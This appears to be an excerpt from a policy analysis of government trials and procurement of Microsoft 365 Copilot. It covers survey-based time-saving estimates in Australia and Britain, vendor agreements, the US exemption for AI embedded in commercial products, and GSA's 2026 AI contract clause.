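The Australian trial cost more than A$1.2 million, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. In the final survey, 69 percent of the 831 respondents agreed that Copilot made them faster and 61 percent that it improved their work. But enthusiasts were probably over-represented. Before using Copilot, 73 percent of respondents were already optimistic about it, compared with 77 percent at the end. Only 330 people answered both surveys. Service delivery staff make up about a quarter of the public service but supplied only about 5 percent of the responses, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix B*.

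Participants thought they saved about an hour on summarising, writing first drafts and looking for information. The Digital Transformation Agency described this both as an hour a day and as an hour for each such activity, which could be very different amounts. Up to 7 percent said Copilot had added time to some activities. Having to check and edit what it wrote used up part of the saving.

A third of participants used Copilot every day and 46 percent used it a few times a week, according to iTnews' *Gov Copilot trial unsettled by usage metrics and unmet expectations*. Some forgot it was there because it was not obvious on the screen, which is awkward for a product whose main advantage is that it sits inside familiar programs. That advantage also did not extend to some programs outside the suite. Agencies had trouble getting Copilot to work with JAWS, an accessibility program, and Janusseal,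 which labels documents by sensitivity.

The Australian Treasury ran a separate 14-week trial of Copilot with more than 200 staff, and the results were less favourable. Before the trial, 6 percent expected Copilot to be of little or no use in their work, but afterwards 59 percent said it was, according to TechFinitive's *Microsoft 365 Copilot trial isn’t treasured by Australian government*.

### Britain's 26 minutes a day

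The most quoted figure comes from the British trial, an average saving of 26 minutes a day. The Government Digital Service (GDS) based it on a survey that 7,115 people answered near the end of the trial. Each person chose a range for the time they saved daily, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". GDS took the middle of each range, counted the top one as 60 minutes, and averaged the results. It calculated that 26 minutes a day would come to 13 working days a year.

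GDS did not time anyone or compare users with colleagues who had no licence. Only 36 percent of the 20,000 licence holders answered its survey, and they were probably the keener ones. Only 2 percent of respondents had never used Copilot, but according to usage records, about 20 percent of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If everyone who ignored the survey had saved nothing, the average saving would fall from 26 minutes to about nine. That assumption is too pessimistic, since some of them certainly used Copilot, but it shows roughly how much the average depends on the people who didn't reply.

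Saving even nine minutes a day could justify the price. Copilot's American list price is $30 a month, so if an official's time costs, for illustration, $40 an hour, it has to save 45 minutes a month to cover the licence. That is about two and a quarter minutes a day over 20 working days. The licence is cheap compared with a salary, though training and support would add to the cost.

The calculation assumes that officials do something useful with the time saved, but GDS could not establish how they used it. Users said they spent more time on strategic work. At the Department for Business and Trade, some said the same, while others mentioned training sessions or a lunchtime walk, which may be good for the official but doesn't increase the department's output.

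### The Department for Business and Trade

The Department for Business and Trade took more care in allocating licences and measuring time saved. It gave about 30 percent of its licences to a random sample of staff, balanced by grade and part of the department. It then asked all users to keep a diary for one week in November 2024, recording each task they did with Copilot, how long it took, and how long it would have taken without it.

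The department counted time spent on Copilot results that officials did not use as a loss. It did the same for tasks that officials took on only because Copilot made them easy, such as making a picture, since that time was arguably lost too. With these adjustments, the average saving on data analysis fell from 2 hours per task to 0.6, and generating images went from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of half an hour. Drafting documents held up best, with a saving of 1.3 hours.

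The department did not calculate a daily saving from these figures, but they are enough for a rough estimate. Multiplying the adjusted saving for each kind of task by the number of times it appears in the diaries gives a little over 600 hours for 300 people in one week. That is about 25 minutes per person per working day, almost the same as the 26 minutes GDS reported. About half of the saving comes from drafting reports and from transcribing or summarising meetings. The two results are not independent, since the department took part in the GDS trial and both rely on users' own estimates. But they suggest that the GDS figure was not simply a result of how GDS averaged its ranges.

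The 25-minute saving is based on very few tasks, because the diarists recorded slightly less than one task each per working day. Microsoft's usage dashboard also suggests light use, with an average of 72 actions per licence holder over 63 working days. If people overestimated how long it would have taken them to write up a meeting, or would not have written it up at all, the real saving is much smaller.

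To check the estimates, the department watched six Copilot users and five non-users do set tasks, and an analyst scored the results without knowing who had used Copilot. These are the only measured comparisons of speed and quality in the two British departments' published results.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with (out of 5) | Accuracy without (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
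| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Copilot users were much faster and more accurate at summarising reports, but slower and less accurate in Excel. They also made slides faster, but with far more mistakes, so measuring only time would have made this look like a success. Only 11 people took part, so differences in skill could explain any of these results, and the department used them only to supplement the diaries.

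The department concluded that it had found no robust evidence of higher productivity. The six non-users it interviewed had not noticed colleagues getting more done. Press coverage and critics can easily make too much of that conclusion, because the department also said that productivity gains were not a key aim of the evaluation and that it had collected little data on them. It had not counted cases closed or briefings delivered, for example, so it could hardly have found robust evidence either way. It left value for money to a separate assessment.

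People who were given a licence at random were no less satisfied than people who had asked for one, which is some evidence that relying on volunteers did not inflate the satisfaction results. But only 18 percent of the 300 diaries came from the random group, or about 54 people, and they were partly self-selected too, because they had been willing to fill in a diary.

### The Department for Work and Pensions

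In January 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions published the British evaluation with the best comparison group. It surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 staff without a licence, chosen to match the users by grade and business area. It then used regression to estimate how much of the difference between the groups remained after allowing for other characteristics, such as age, job and keenness on AI.

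On this estimate, Copilot saved an average of 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. It saved 26 minutes on searching for information and 25 minutes on writing emails. Because both are larger than 19, the average is presumably per task and not a daily total, so the gap between it and the GDS figure of 26 does not show that the better method lowered the estimate. On a seven-point scale, users also rated their job satisfaction 0.56 points higher than non-users did, and the quality of their work 0.49 points higher.

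The Department for Work and Pensions acknowledged weaknesses in its trial. It had taken no measurements beforehand, all the outcomes were self-reported, and people who hurry to get a licence may differ from their colleagues in ways that a survey doesn't capture. Users who want to keep their licence also have a reason to rate Copilot generously. The trial covered only central office staff, so it provides no evidence about Jobcentres, where officials deal with the public.

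### What a trial of one product can justify

None of the four evaluations compared Copilot with a rival assistant. The closest comparison came from one disabled user at the Department for Business and Trade, who preferred Copilot to another accessibility product because Copilot was embedded in the office programs. The department removed the other product's name before publication.

A trial of this kind can show that Copilot is worth more than it costs, compared with having no assistant. To show that Copilot is the best choice, an agency has to compare the net benefit of each option, which is its value minus its price and setup cost. Suppose a department finds that Copilot is worth $100 per user per month and costs $30, for a net benefit of $70. If a rival is worth $110 and costs $20, including the work of connecting it to the department's files, its net benefit is $90 and the department should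 prefer it. If the rival is worth only $60, its net benefit is $40 and the department should keep Copilot. The Copilot trial would produce the same results in both cases because it doesn't test the rival.

The rival could be Microsoft's own free version of Copilot. The Department for Work and Pensions made that version available to all staff in April 2025, after its surveys. Anyone deciding whether to buy a paid licence there now needs to know how much it adds to the free version. If the free version provides $80 of the $100 in value, the paid licence adds only $20 and is not worth $30. The department's evaluation covers only the paid version, so it doesn't show how much the paid licence adds.

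About a third of the tasks recorded in the Department for Business and Trade's diaries were simple questions, brainstorming, images, emails and checking one's own writing, for which a free chatbot would often do. But these tasks account for less than a fifth of the estimated time saved. Much more came from meetings, where Copilot's integration with Teams is a real advantage, and from drafting reports, where integration may or may not help.

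The officials could reasonably defend testing only Copilot. They wanted to know whether a tool they could deploy at once was worth its price, and trialling it was the quickest way to find out. A fair comparison would have meant getting several assistants through security checks and connecting each to government files, and the products would have changed before it finished. The Digital Transformation Agency called its trial the first of a generative AI tool in the Australian government and expected to look at others. It also advised agencies to choose products that suited their own work, and said other tools might be better for writing code, generating images or searching research databases.

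Under that advice, each agency would make the comparison missing from the central trial. This is harder once staff are attached to one product. In Australia, 86 percent of participants wanted to keep Copilot, and 82 percent of the British users said they would not want to go back to working without it. At the Department for Work and Pensions, half the users had been extremely interested in getting a licence, and 77 percent were later extremely interested in extending it. These are good results for Copilot, but they also mean that withdrawing the licences to try something else would be unpopular.

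Some participants in the Australian trial worried about lock-in. Information Age reported that Fechner told the Senate committee the trial would not lock the public service in to Microsoft's products. He was probably right about the six-month trial itself, since agencies could let the licences lapse. Their existing dependence on Microsoft's office suite was more serious.

### What Microsoft controlled during the trials

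Microsoft changed Copilot while the governments were testing it. It released 60 updates between the start of the Australian trial and the final evaluation, and agencies installed them at different times or not at all. The Digital Transformation Agency therefore found it hard to tell whether users were reacting to Copilot or to their own agency's settings. In Britain, Microsoft introduced agents and renamed the chat application partway through the trial, and some departments struggled to keep up. A favourable result from December 2024 is weak evidence about the product a department would buy in 2026, which may be much better or behave differently.

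The British departments also relied on Microsoft for data on how much staff used Copilot. Its dashboard showed the Department for Business and Trade the total use of each program but not the use by each licence holder, so analysts could not compare what people wrote in their diaries with their recorded use. GDS obtained usage data for 14,500 of the 20,000 users.

In Australia, Microsoft provided training and attended meetings of the board that ran the trial as a non-voting observer. The Digital Transformation Agency first took outside advice on conflicts of interest, and the board did not review or endorse the evaluation. Microsoft had to hear about the faults to fix them, but no competitor had the same chance to learn what Australian officials wanted from an assistant.

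### The British agreement

Britain's current memorandum with Microsoft, the Strategic Partnership Arrangement 2024, runs until 31 October 2029, according to Crown Commercial Service's *Webinar*. Microsoft announced that the memorandum gives public bodies a discount on Microsoft 365 Copilot for the first time. The discount took effect a month into the government's large trial, seven months before GDS published the results. Earlier pilots in the participating organisations had involved at most 300 licences each. The memorandum doesn't oblige anyone to buy Copilot, but negotiators could not use the trial's findings to ask for better terms.

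The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, described the previous three-year arrangement as "largely a pricing agreement". The two sides had not agreed renewal terms when it was due to expire in April 2024. Computer Weekly's *NAO flags shortcomings in government preferential pricing deals with big tech suppliers* (2025) reports that they extended it briefly and that commercial officials brought in the Central Digital and Data Office, then the government's digital policy unit, to help restart the talks. Officials from that unit had reportedly admitted that lock-in was weakening the government's bargaining position with cloud companies.

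The government wants more agreements like this. Briefly's *UK eyes more tech megadeals after Microsoft pact* reports that Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, told MPs it was negotiating for the whole of government, starting with laptops and other services for staff, and also cloud computing. She presented this as a response to weak competition among the main suppliers.

### The Australian agreement

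Australia had its trial results well before it signed its sixth volume sourcing agreement with Microsoft in February 2026. It also had a review of its single-seller agreements by SolsticeIT, a consultancy hired by the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA). The reviewers found that the DTA was negotiating without input from the large agencies that use the products, which led to underwhelming discounts and terms, according to iTnews' *DTA cuts government's biggest tech buyers out of vendor talks*. This is a particular weakness when buying AI, because the agencies with the most users are likely to know the most about an assistant's faults.

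The reviewers rated the risk of lock-in from the agreements as low, reasoning that the agreements themselves do not make agencies dependent on a seller. That seems right, since the cost of leaving comes from the suite itself. On AusTender, the government's procurement website, officials justified a limited tender for the previous Microsoft arrangement by stating that there was "no reasonable alternative or substitute". The same clause covers exclusive rights, and only Microsoft can license its software, so officials may still have considered Google's suite usable. But the limited tender shows that the government did not use the arrangement to make suites compete.

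The new agreement makes individual agencies more responsible for what they buy. Until July 2026, Microsoft treated the federal government as a single customer with a shared pool of licences. Each agency now needs its own enrolment but still pays the whole-of-government price, according to iTnews' *Fed gov faces major M365 licensing change*. Copilot is optional, so an agency can check its own usage and buy licences only for staff who benefit.

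The Australian negotiators won concessions beyond price. The Digital Transformation Agency said the agreement had stronger provisions on governance, reporting, security, liability and the handling of government data. If these apply to Copilot as they do to email, they matter a lot, because Copilot reads an agency's files. Microsoft's training fund also covers ethical use of AI. But in its announcement the agency did not mention any terms on how the assistant behaves, or any duty on Microsoft to disclose test results or to warn agencies before it changes the model. The unpublished contract may include such terms, but the government would have had good reason to announce them. The agency's only specific claim about AI was that the agreement would help the public service adopt it faster.

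The Digital Transformation Agency also publishes model clauses for agencies buying AI. It tells them to consider the government's AI ethics principles and responsible-use policy before they approach the market or draft a contract. An agency might add Copilot to its existing Microsoft order without approaching the market or drafting a contract.

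## The US exemption for AI embedded in common commercial products

American agencies may also be able to add an AI assistant to their office software without following the federal rules for buying AI, because those rules exempt AI embedded in common commercial products. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management and purchasing policy for federal agencies, issued the rules in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memo usually called M-25-22.

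The exemption comes from the Advancing American AI Act, which Congress passed in December 2022, within a month of ChatGPT's release. The Act requires OMB to ensure that contracts for AI systems follow OMB's guidance on AI. It defines an AI system broadly as any software that runs wholly or partly on AI, including AI built into another system. But it excludes "any common commercial product within which artificial intelligence is embedded", giving word processors and map navigation systems as examples. At the time, the AI in a word processor mostly corrected grammar and suggested the next few words. The wording may outlast the memo, since a bill from Rep. Ted Lieu's office repeats it.

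### Two questions about the product

OMB tells agencies to consider whether a product is widely available to the public for commercial use, or is specialised or customised for agencies. They should also consider whether it has substantial purposes other than AI, or whether AI is "a primary purpose". OMB's examples imply that an exempt product must meet both criteria, though OMB did not say so outright. An ordinary word processor with AI for "suggesting text or correcting spelling and grammar" would probably be exempt, but one that people use mainly for its AI would probably fall under the memo, even if anyone can buy it.

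| Product | Widely available? | Substantial purposes other than AI? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text suggestions in a word processor | Yes | Yes | Exempt |
| Copilot Chat, at no extra charge | Yes | Yes for Word, no for the assistant alone | Unclear |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, licensed separately | Yes | Few, if any | Covered |
| G7, the government package with Copilot | Only its commercial counterpart | Yes for the package, no for Copilot alone | Unclear |

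Of these four cases, OMB directly addressed only text suggestions. It did not explain whether officials should treat Copilot Chat as part of Word, where Microsoft puts it, or as a separate product. The assistant is exempt as part of Word, but not as a separate product, because it has no purpose except AI.

The exemption depends on the purposes of the surrounding product, and OMB set no limit on how capable the AI inside it may be. Read literally, the exemption would let Microsoft keep improving the assistant in Word, at least until people used Word mainly for its AI. OMB gave agencies no way to tell when that has happened. One could still argue that OMB had only modest functions in mind, such as correcting grammar, and an assistant that drafts a whole briefing does far more than that.

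Microsoft 365 Copilot is easier to classify when an agency buys it separately, because the agency is paying specifically for AI and can keep Word without Copilot. Microsoft could argue that Copilot is a feature of the suite because it works through the suite's programs and files, but that argument seems weak for a product that is priced and ordered separately.

The same Copilot may be exempt when it comes as part of G7. A package of email, documents and security tools plainly has substantial purposes other than AI. But AI could also be one of its primary purposes, since Copilot is one of the main things G7 adds to G5. OMB wrote as if a product with substantial other purposes could not also have AI as a primary purpose. An agency could assess Copilot separately from the rest of the package, but OMB does not tell it to.

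G7's availability is also in question, because Microsoft sells it only to government customers. *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), the OMB memo that M-25-22 replaced, gave a customised word processor bought by an agency as an example of a product that would probably not be exempt. OMB dropped that example in 2025 but kept customisation in the test. It has not explained whether an edition for the whole government counts as customised. If it does, M-25-22 would also cover G3 and G5, including their spell-checkers, and the exemption would have little effect in federal offices.

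An official would therefore probably treat G7 as an ordinary commercial product running in a government cloud. If so, whether the rules apply depends on how Microsoft packages Copilot. An agency that buys Copilot as an add-on has to follow the memo, but an agency that gets the same Copilot in G7 may not have to.

### What an exempt product does without

For AI that isn't exempt, OMB sets out protections of very different strength:

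| Protection | What agencies have to do for covered AI |
|---|---|
| Review by a cross-functional team | Must have a process for convening one, and should follow it |
| Terms against lock-in, including portability of data and models | Must include them where applicable |
| Ban on training commercial AI with non-public agency data | Must include it, unless the agency explicitly consents |
| Right to monitor and evaluate performance | Must include it |
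| Performance standards for new versions | Encouraged to require them |
| Notice before the vendor adds AI features | Should consider requiring it |

The cross-functional team includes specialists in areas such as purchasing, security, privacy and law, and it has to identify the risks of the purchase. Without the team, whoever turns on an AI assistant may have no reason to consult a privacy lawyer.

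The training ban matters a great deal for an assistant that reads an agency's files. It is permanent and covers both officials' inputs and the AI's outputs. The vendor of an exempt product may promise the same in its standard terms, but the agency would then depend on the vendor to keep offering those terms.

Monitoring rights would help agencies deal with the constant updates that made the Australian trial hard to interpret. Under the memo, an agency tests the AI on its own data, which should resemble its real work and be hidden from the vendor. The vendor has to allow enough access and time for the tests. An agency could repeat the same tests every quarter to find out whether an update had made the assistant worse.

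In a footnote on lock-in, OMB suggests that agencies favour vendors that avoid product tying, bulk pricing, minimum spending requirements and exclusive discounts. Microsoft's packages and the OneGov discounts involve some of these practices. An agency choosing a separate assistant could therefore count bundling against a vendor, but it might never make that comparison for an assistant included in an exempt bundle. The criteria are only suggestions, so an agency could ignore them in either case.

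The provision on new features is the closest OMB comes to addressing AI added during a contract, and it is the weakest of the protections. It is also in the wrong place, because an agency has no reason to apply an AI purchasing memo to software without significant AI. Notice would be most useful in a contract for ordinary office software, where a new assistant might come as a surprise.

Agencies can still ask for any of these terms when they buy an exempt product, but they have less leverage with a reluctant vendor because they can't say that federal policy requires the terms.

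### How renewals bring in older contracts

The memo applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, which was 180 days after its publication. It also applies to older contracts if an agency uses an option to renew or extend them after that date. For example, a one-year contract signed in January 2025, with options for further years, would have come under the memo when the agency renewed it in January 2026.

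A longer contract can delay this. If the agency had instead signed for three years with no options, the memo would not apply until it replaced the contract in January 2028. Microsoft began putting Copilot Chat into its office programs in September 2025, so the agency could use the assistant for more than two years before then. OMB also did not mention amendments that add a product to an existing contract, so even a separately licensed Copilot might fall outside the rules for a time if an agency added it to an old agreement.

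Contract renewal makes no difference for an exempt product. If the exemption doesn't cover a product, renewal gives the agency a chance to ask for portability and other terms, but the agency's switching costs may already have risen by then.

### Other federal rules on embedded AI

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a companion memo published the same day, governs how agencies use AI. Its requirements apply to the AI function, not the whole system around it, so an AI feature in Word isn't exempt just because Word is mostly a word processor.

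The strictest requirements apply to high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. If officials relied on Copilot in this way to decide who receives a benefit, the agency would have to test it beforehand, assess its impact, monitor it and, where appropriate, let people appeal to a human. An agency without access to the model can test it by querying it and examining the answers. These safeguards do not apply to limited pilots, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive them in writing.

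Lawyers could dispute whether the exemption for common commercial products also limits the companion memo. OMB included the Act's definition of an "AI system", and the law firm Wiley, in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, treats that definition as part of the framework of both memos. But OMB based the companion memo's scope on the term "AI", which it defined separately and without the exemption. The safeguards therefore probably apply however an agency got its assistant. High-impact uses are hard to notice in practice, because an official asking Copilot to assess a benefit claim looks much like a colleague asking it to tidy up an email.

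In December 2025 OMB added rules on large language models, the kind of AI behind Copilot and Gemini. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, carries out a presidential order requiring the models the government buys to be truthful and ideologically neutral. It applies to any language model an agency procures, with no exemption for common commercial products. Agencies must also request information about models built into other software.

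At a minimum, an agency must ask for the acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or system and its known risks, guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that break the principles. If practicable, it must add the new requirements to an existing contract before extending it. These rules restore some transparency an agency loses under the exemption, but they do not require portability, a ban on training or regular performance tests. They expire in December 2027 unless OMB extends them.

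OMB acknowledged that an agency buying through a reseller or a software platform may get less information, because what it learns depends on whether the model's developer will cooperate. An agency using Copilot is in this position. OMB also did not make clear whether an agency "procures" a model that a vendor adds to existing software at no charge.

### What the public inventories show

The Act also requires agencies to keep an annual inventory of their uses of AI, and they publish most of the entries. The exemption has not kept office assistants out of the inventory. OMB's *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024) already required agencies to include AI embedded in other systems.

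For 2025, OMB introduced a shorter form of reporting for 20 common uses of AI, including drafting documents, summarising reports, transcribing meetings and using AI tools in word processors. In its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), OMB called it "impracticable" to report every off-the-shelf product individually, but said that the law did not allow agencies to omit these products entirely. High-impact uses still need their own entries. The Defense Department does not have to file an inventory.

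The short form can reveal very little. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, a small agency that decides disputes over workplace safety citations, reported using AI in word processors. Its *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025) lists the product as "Microsoft 365 apps" and the number of users as 1 to 100. That could mean Copilot or a grammar checker, but the commission answered "no" for drafting and summarising documents with AI, so it was probably something like a grammar checker. An individual entry, by contrast, has up to 23 fields, including the problem the AI should solve, what it produces and whether it involves personal information. Deployed high-impact uses have nine more.

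Agencies reported 3,611 individual uses in 2025, more than twice the previous year's total, according to ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventories for the Brookings Institution, told FedScoop that the growth probably came from new uses, better reporting and NASA, which had greatly expanded its list. Five large agencies have accounted for more than half of all reported uses in each of the past three years, according to the Brookings Institution's *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*.

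Among the individual entries, Government Executive (2026) found 102 uses that ran on some version of Copilot, just under 3 percent of the total. This count is a poor measure of how many officials use Copilot, because one entry can cover a whole department and agencies can report Copilot's most common functions on the short form.

The same inventories contain 445 high-impact uses, 215 of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs. One is summarising clinical data. OMB lists summarising a long report as a common use, so an ordinary office function can become high-impact when the documents are medical records.

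### AI that bypassed purchasing rules in US cities

City governments do not have to follow OMB's memos, but their experience shows what happens when safeguards depend on a formal purchase. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities, most of them in technology or innovation departments, between December 2023 and June 2024. They also read the cities' purchasing handbooks, AI policies and contract templates where they could get them.

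The researchers concluded that cities most often acquire AI without a formal competition. Employees used free subscriptions, accepted donations, joined another government's contract, or used purchasing cards for purchases too small to require a competition. These routes often avoided the usual reviews. One IT director, given the pseudonym Adrian, said that central staff knew little about other departments' small purchases and had little control over them. Another city centrally reviewed everything involving a vendor, including donations.

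Some AI came with software the cities already used. Six interviewees said it was difficult to disable AI features embedded in necessary systems, such as new productivity features in enterprise software. Two said that vendors had refused to let their cities opt out of new AI features, and three said that vendors had refused to let their cities opt out of having city data used for training. One city stopped paying for the video-meeting service Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker, but replacing the suite that holds a city's email and files is much harder.

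Three of the cities had set up an AI review outside the formal purchasing process, so it could also cover free and cheap tools. Its effect depended on whether the reviewers could stop a purchase. In one city where they could, an IT director called Rebecca rejected a vendor that called basic performance information "proprietary". In other cities reviewers lacked that power, and purchases went ahead even when vendors had not met the city's standards.

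The sample is small and leans towards large cities, partly because the researchers found participants through personal contacts. They did not interview vendors or count purchases, so the finding that agencies acquire most AI without formal competition is based on employees' accounts. The interviews took place before Microsoft and Google added their assistants to standard plans. Still, the study gives a good reason to doubt that ending the federal exemption would be enough. If an agency checks AI only when it solicits bids, it will miss a feature added in an update, whether or not the product is exempt.

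### The case for exempting ordinary software

The main argument for the exemption is that reviewing every product that contains AI would overwhelm agencies. If a department used 400 such programs and specialists spent ten hours on each one every quarter to keep up with changes, the reviews would take 16,000 hours a year, or about eight full-time employees. Much of that work would concern spell-checkers and maps. The specialists could do more good by examining an AI system that helps decide disability claims.

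This is a strong argument for exempting most ordinary software, but a weak one for the assistants in the two main office suites. Even a 2,000-hour review would occupy only one employee for a year, and one agency could do it for the others, as already happens with security assessments under FedRAMP. Congress could keep the exemption for grammar checkers and still require a review of any assistant that can search an agency's files. That rule would be easier to apply than a test of whether a product has "substantial" purposes other than AI.

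Another argument for the exemption is that most of the risk comes from how officials use AI, which the companion memo already covers. This is true of a biased decision on a benefit claim, but less so of lock-in or the use of agency data for training. Those depend on the contract, and an agency has the most bargaining power before it signs.

The exemption also fits a long-standing federal preference for commercial products, which Congress wrote into law more than three decades ago. In April 2026 OMB reinforced that preference with M-26-12, *Increasing the Acquisition of Commercial Products and Services*. More than two-thirds of federal contract spending in fiscal year 2024 had gone to non-commercial products and services, and OMB wanted agencies to stop paying for custom work when a commercial product would do. An agency that plans to solicit a non-commercial product now needs approval from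 its senior procurement executive.

M-26-12 makes it harder for an agency to commission its own AI system, although it does not mention AI. An agency that wants its assistant to behave differently or keep better records will usually have to persuade a commercial vendor to change an existing product. M-26-12 gives office suites no advantage over separate commercial assistants such as ChatGPT.

OMB allows for customisation, since the preference for commercial products extends to those a vendor can modify to meet an agency's needs. But under M-25-22, a product customised for an agency may lose its exemption. An agency that negotiates a special version of an office assistant could have to carry out reviews and add contract terms that the standard version would not require. This extra work gives officials with little time a reason to take the standard version.

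## The contract clause GSA wrote for AI

In 2026 GSA wrote a contract clause for AI that covers office assistants, including some that may be exempt from OMB's rules as common commercial products. In its drafts, GSA also asked contractors to promise that their models would be truthful and politically neutral. GSA dropped most of that promise from the final version but kept the right to test a model and to stop using it.

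### Two drafts and a final text

A draft of the clause first circulated in January 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The version that alarmed the industry came out on 6 March. GSA planned to add it to its Schedule contracts within weeks, through a regular update to their standard terms, and allowed little time for comment, according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026). GSA then delayed the update and accepted comments until 3 April, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

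GSA published a revised draft in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 17 June. The notice, GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation* (2026), invited comments until 3 August. GSA held a public listening session on 14 July, where officials asked for specific improvements, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). GSA received more than 75 comments.

At the end of September GSA issued the final text as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its own acquisition rules for a category of contracts before formally changing them. Contracting officers, who sign contracts for the government, could use the clause at once and had to use it from 19 October. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that they may also add it to existing contracts. The deviation lasts until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking,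 and GSA has given no dates for the rulemaking.

### Office assistants and the contracts they come under

The March draft applied to contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities", and GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) used the Advancing American AI Act's definition of an AI system. That definition excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, so the draft probably did not cover an assistant inside a word processor. In June GSA made this exception explicit and also exempted contracts in which the AI was incidental to the agency's main purchase.

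The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents companies that sell commercial products to the federal government, argued for a wider exception in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). It pointed out that GSA's examples, word processors and map navigation, sounded like consumer tools, so it was unclear whether business software with an AI "copilot" qualified. The Coalition asked GSA to exempt AI features in commercial products generally, including large business platforms.

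According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause covers chatbots, generative assistants, agents and document or productivity tools with a language model, provided the model is a material feature of the product and government data goes into it or comes out of it. Microsoft 365 Copilot clearly qualifies. G7 very probably does too, even though it may be exempt from OMB's rules, because GSA's only test of the product itself is whether the language model is a material feature.

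Copilot Chat is a harder case because a vendor could argue that a free assistant is not a material feature of a package that agencies buy for email and documents. The clause also drops out of the contract when the agency does not require the AI function, have access to it or use it on government data. Microsoft leaves the assistant in Word and Excel off by default for US government customers, so the clause might have no effect until an administrator turns the assistant on. The reseller's duty to give the agency documents and notices would then depend on that setting, and the reseller might not know that it had changed.

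GSA planned to add the clause to its Schedule contracts in an update on 6 November. For office software, this update matters more than any single new contract, because agencies buy Microsoft's products from resellers under the Schedule contracts. But agencies had to opt in to Microsoft's OneGov offer by 30 September, almost three weeks before the clause became mandatory, and their discounts can last up to three years. A contracting officer can ask to add the clause to an order placed under that offer, but a vendor that already has the business has little reason to take on new duties without getting something in return.

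GSA has announced at least two other AI deals since the clause took effect. One is with (US)AI, a small Maryland company offering agencies discounts until September 2028 (Konkel, 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*). The other is the Anthropic discount that Wilkinson reported on 27 October. A new GSA contract for a language model should contain the clause if government data will pass through the model. If GSA made either deal by amending an older contract, the officer could choose whether to include the clause. It is unclear whether either deal includes it.

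### Who owns and controls the data

In March GSA proposed that the government own everything its staff put into an AI system and everything the system produced. Contractors could not use that data to train or improve models for other customers, or to guide their own advertising, sales or strategy. The second restriction would matter for a suite vendor, which could otherwise learn what to sell an agency next from how it used one product. Contractors would also have to restrict human access to the data, log any access they needed, and delete everything when the contract ended.

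Companies objected most to the ownership terms. When an assistant uses a contractor's own reference library to answer a question, the answer may contain parts of that library, and the June draft gave the government ownership of the answer. The Coalition asked GSA to protect such material, including anything a company developed independently after the contract began. GSA largely agreed. The final text protects material "developed independently of" the contract and no longer counts underlying proprietary data as part of the output.

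GSA also protected records of how officials use AI. If staff at a regulator suddenly asked many questions about one company's accounts, the pattern could reveal an investigation even if no single question did. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement specialist who had criticised free software offers, proposed a test for such cases at the July session, and GSA adopted something close to it. The final clause protects records that reveal the government's nonpublic work, individually or together.

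Both drafts also included terms against lock-in. In March GSA wanted agencies to be able to export their data, including conversations and uploaded documents, in a form that would let another system rebuild it. In June it barred extra charges that would materially impair a move to another service, and it also asked contractors for tools to migrate custom developments. The Coalition wanted vendors to be able to charge for exports and rely on their existing standard export tools. It argued that a business platform cannot easily separate its AI from the rest of its software.

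These terms could help an agency that had built its own agents. In the earlier example, the cost of rebuilding those agents raised the incumbent's maximum premium from $16.67 to $20 per user per month. If the export tools halved that cost, the maximum would fall to $18.33. The agency would still have to move its email and files and retrain its staff, so most of the lock-in would remain.

The March draft also let the agency and the contractor revise the terms on data rights, portability and model changes in each order. This could help an agency with unusual needs, but a vendor could also use it to press a locked-in customer to give up portability. GSA did not allow such changes to its political neutrality requirement.

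### Notice of changes and access to the next model

An agency that has approved one version of an assistant can be using a different one a month later. In June GSA proposed that contractors give 30 days' written notice before they add, replace or materially change a model, or change the companies that develop and run it. Under that wording, a contractor supplying Copilot would have had to notify agencies before Microsoft added Claude.

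The Coalition replied that contractors often learn about a model change only when its developer publishes release notes. It wanted to limit the duty to changes that a contractor knew about or could reasonably discover. This limit would especially help resellers, who may know no more about Copilot's next update than their customers do.

According to Will, the final clause gives contractors seven calendar days to report a change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes a model's answers worse or less truthful. In both drafts, the seven days started when the contractor identified the change. That wording gives contractors little reason to look for problems, since a company that never tests for bias will not identify an increase in it.

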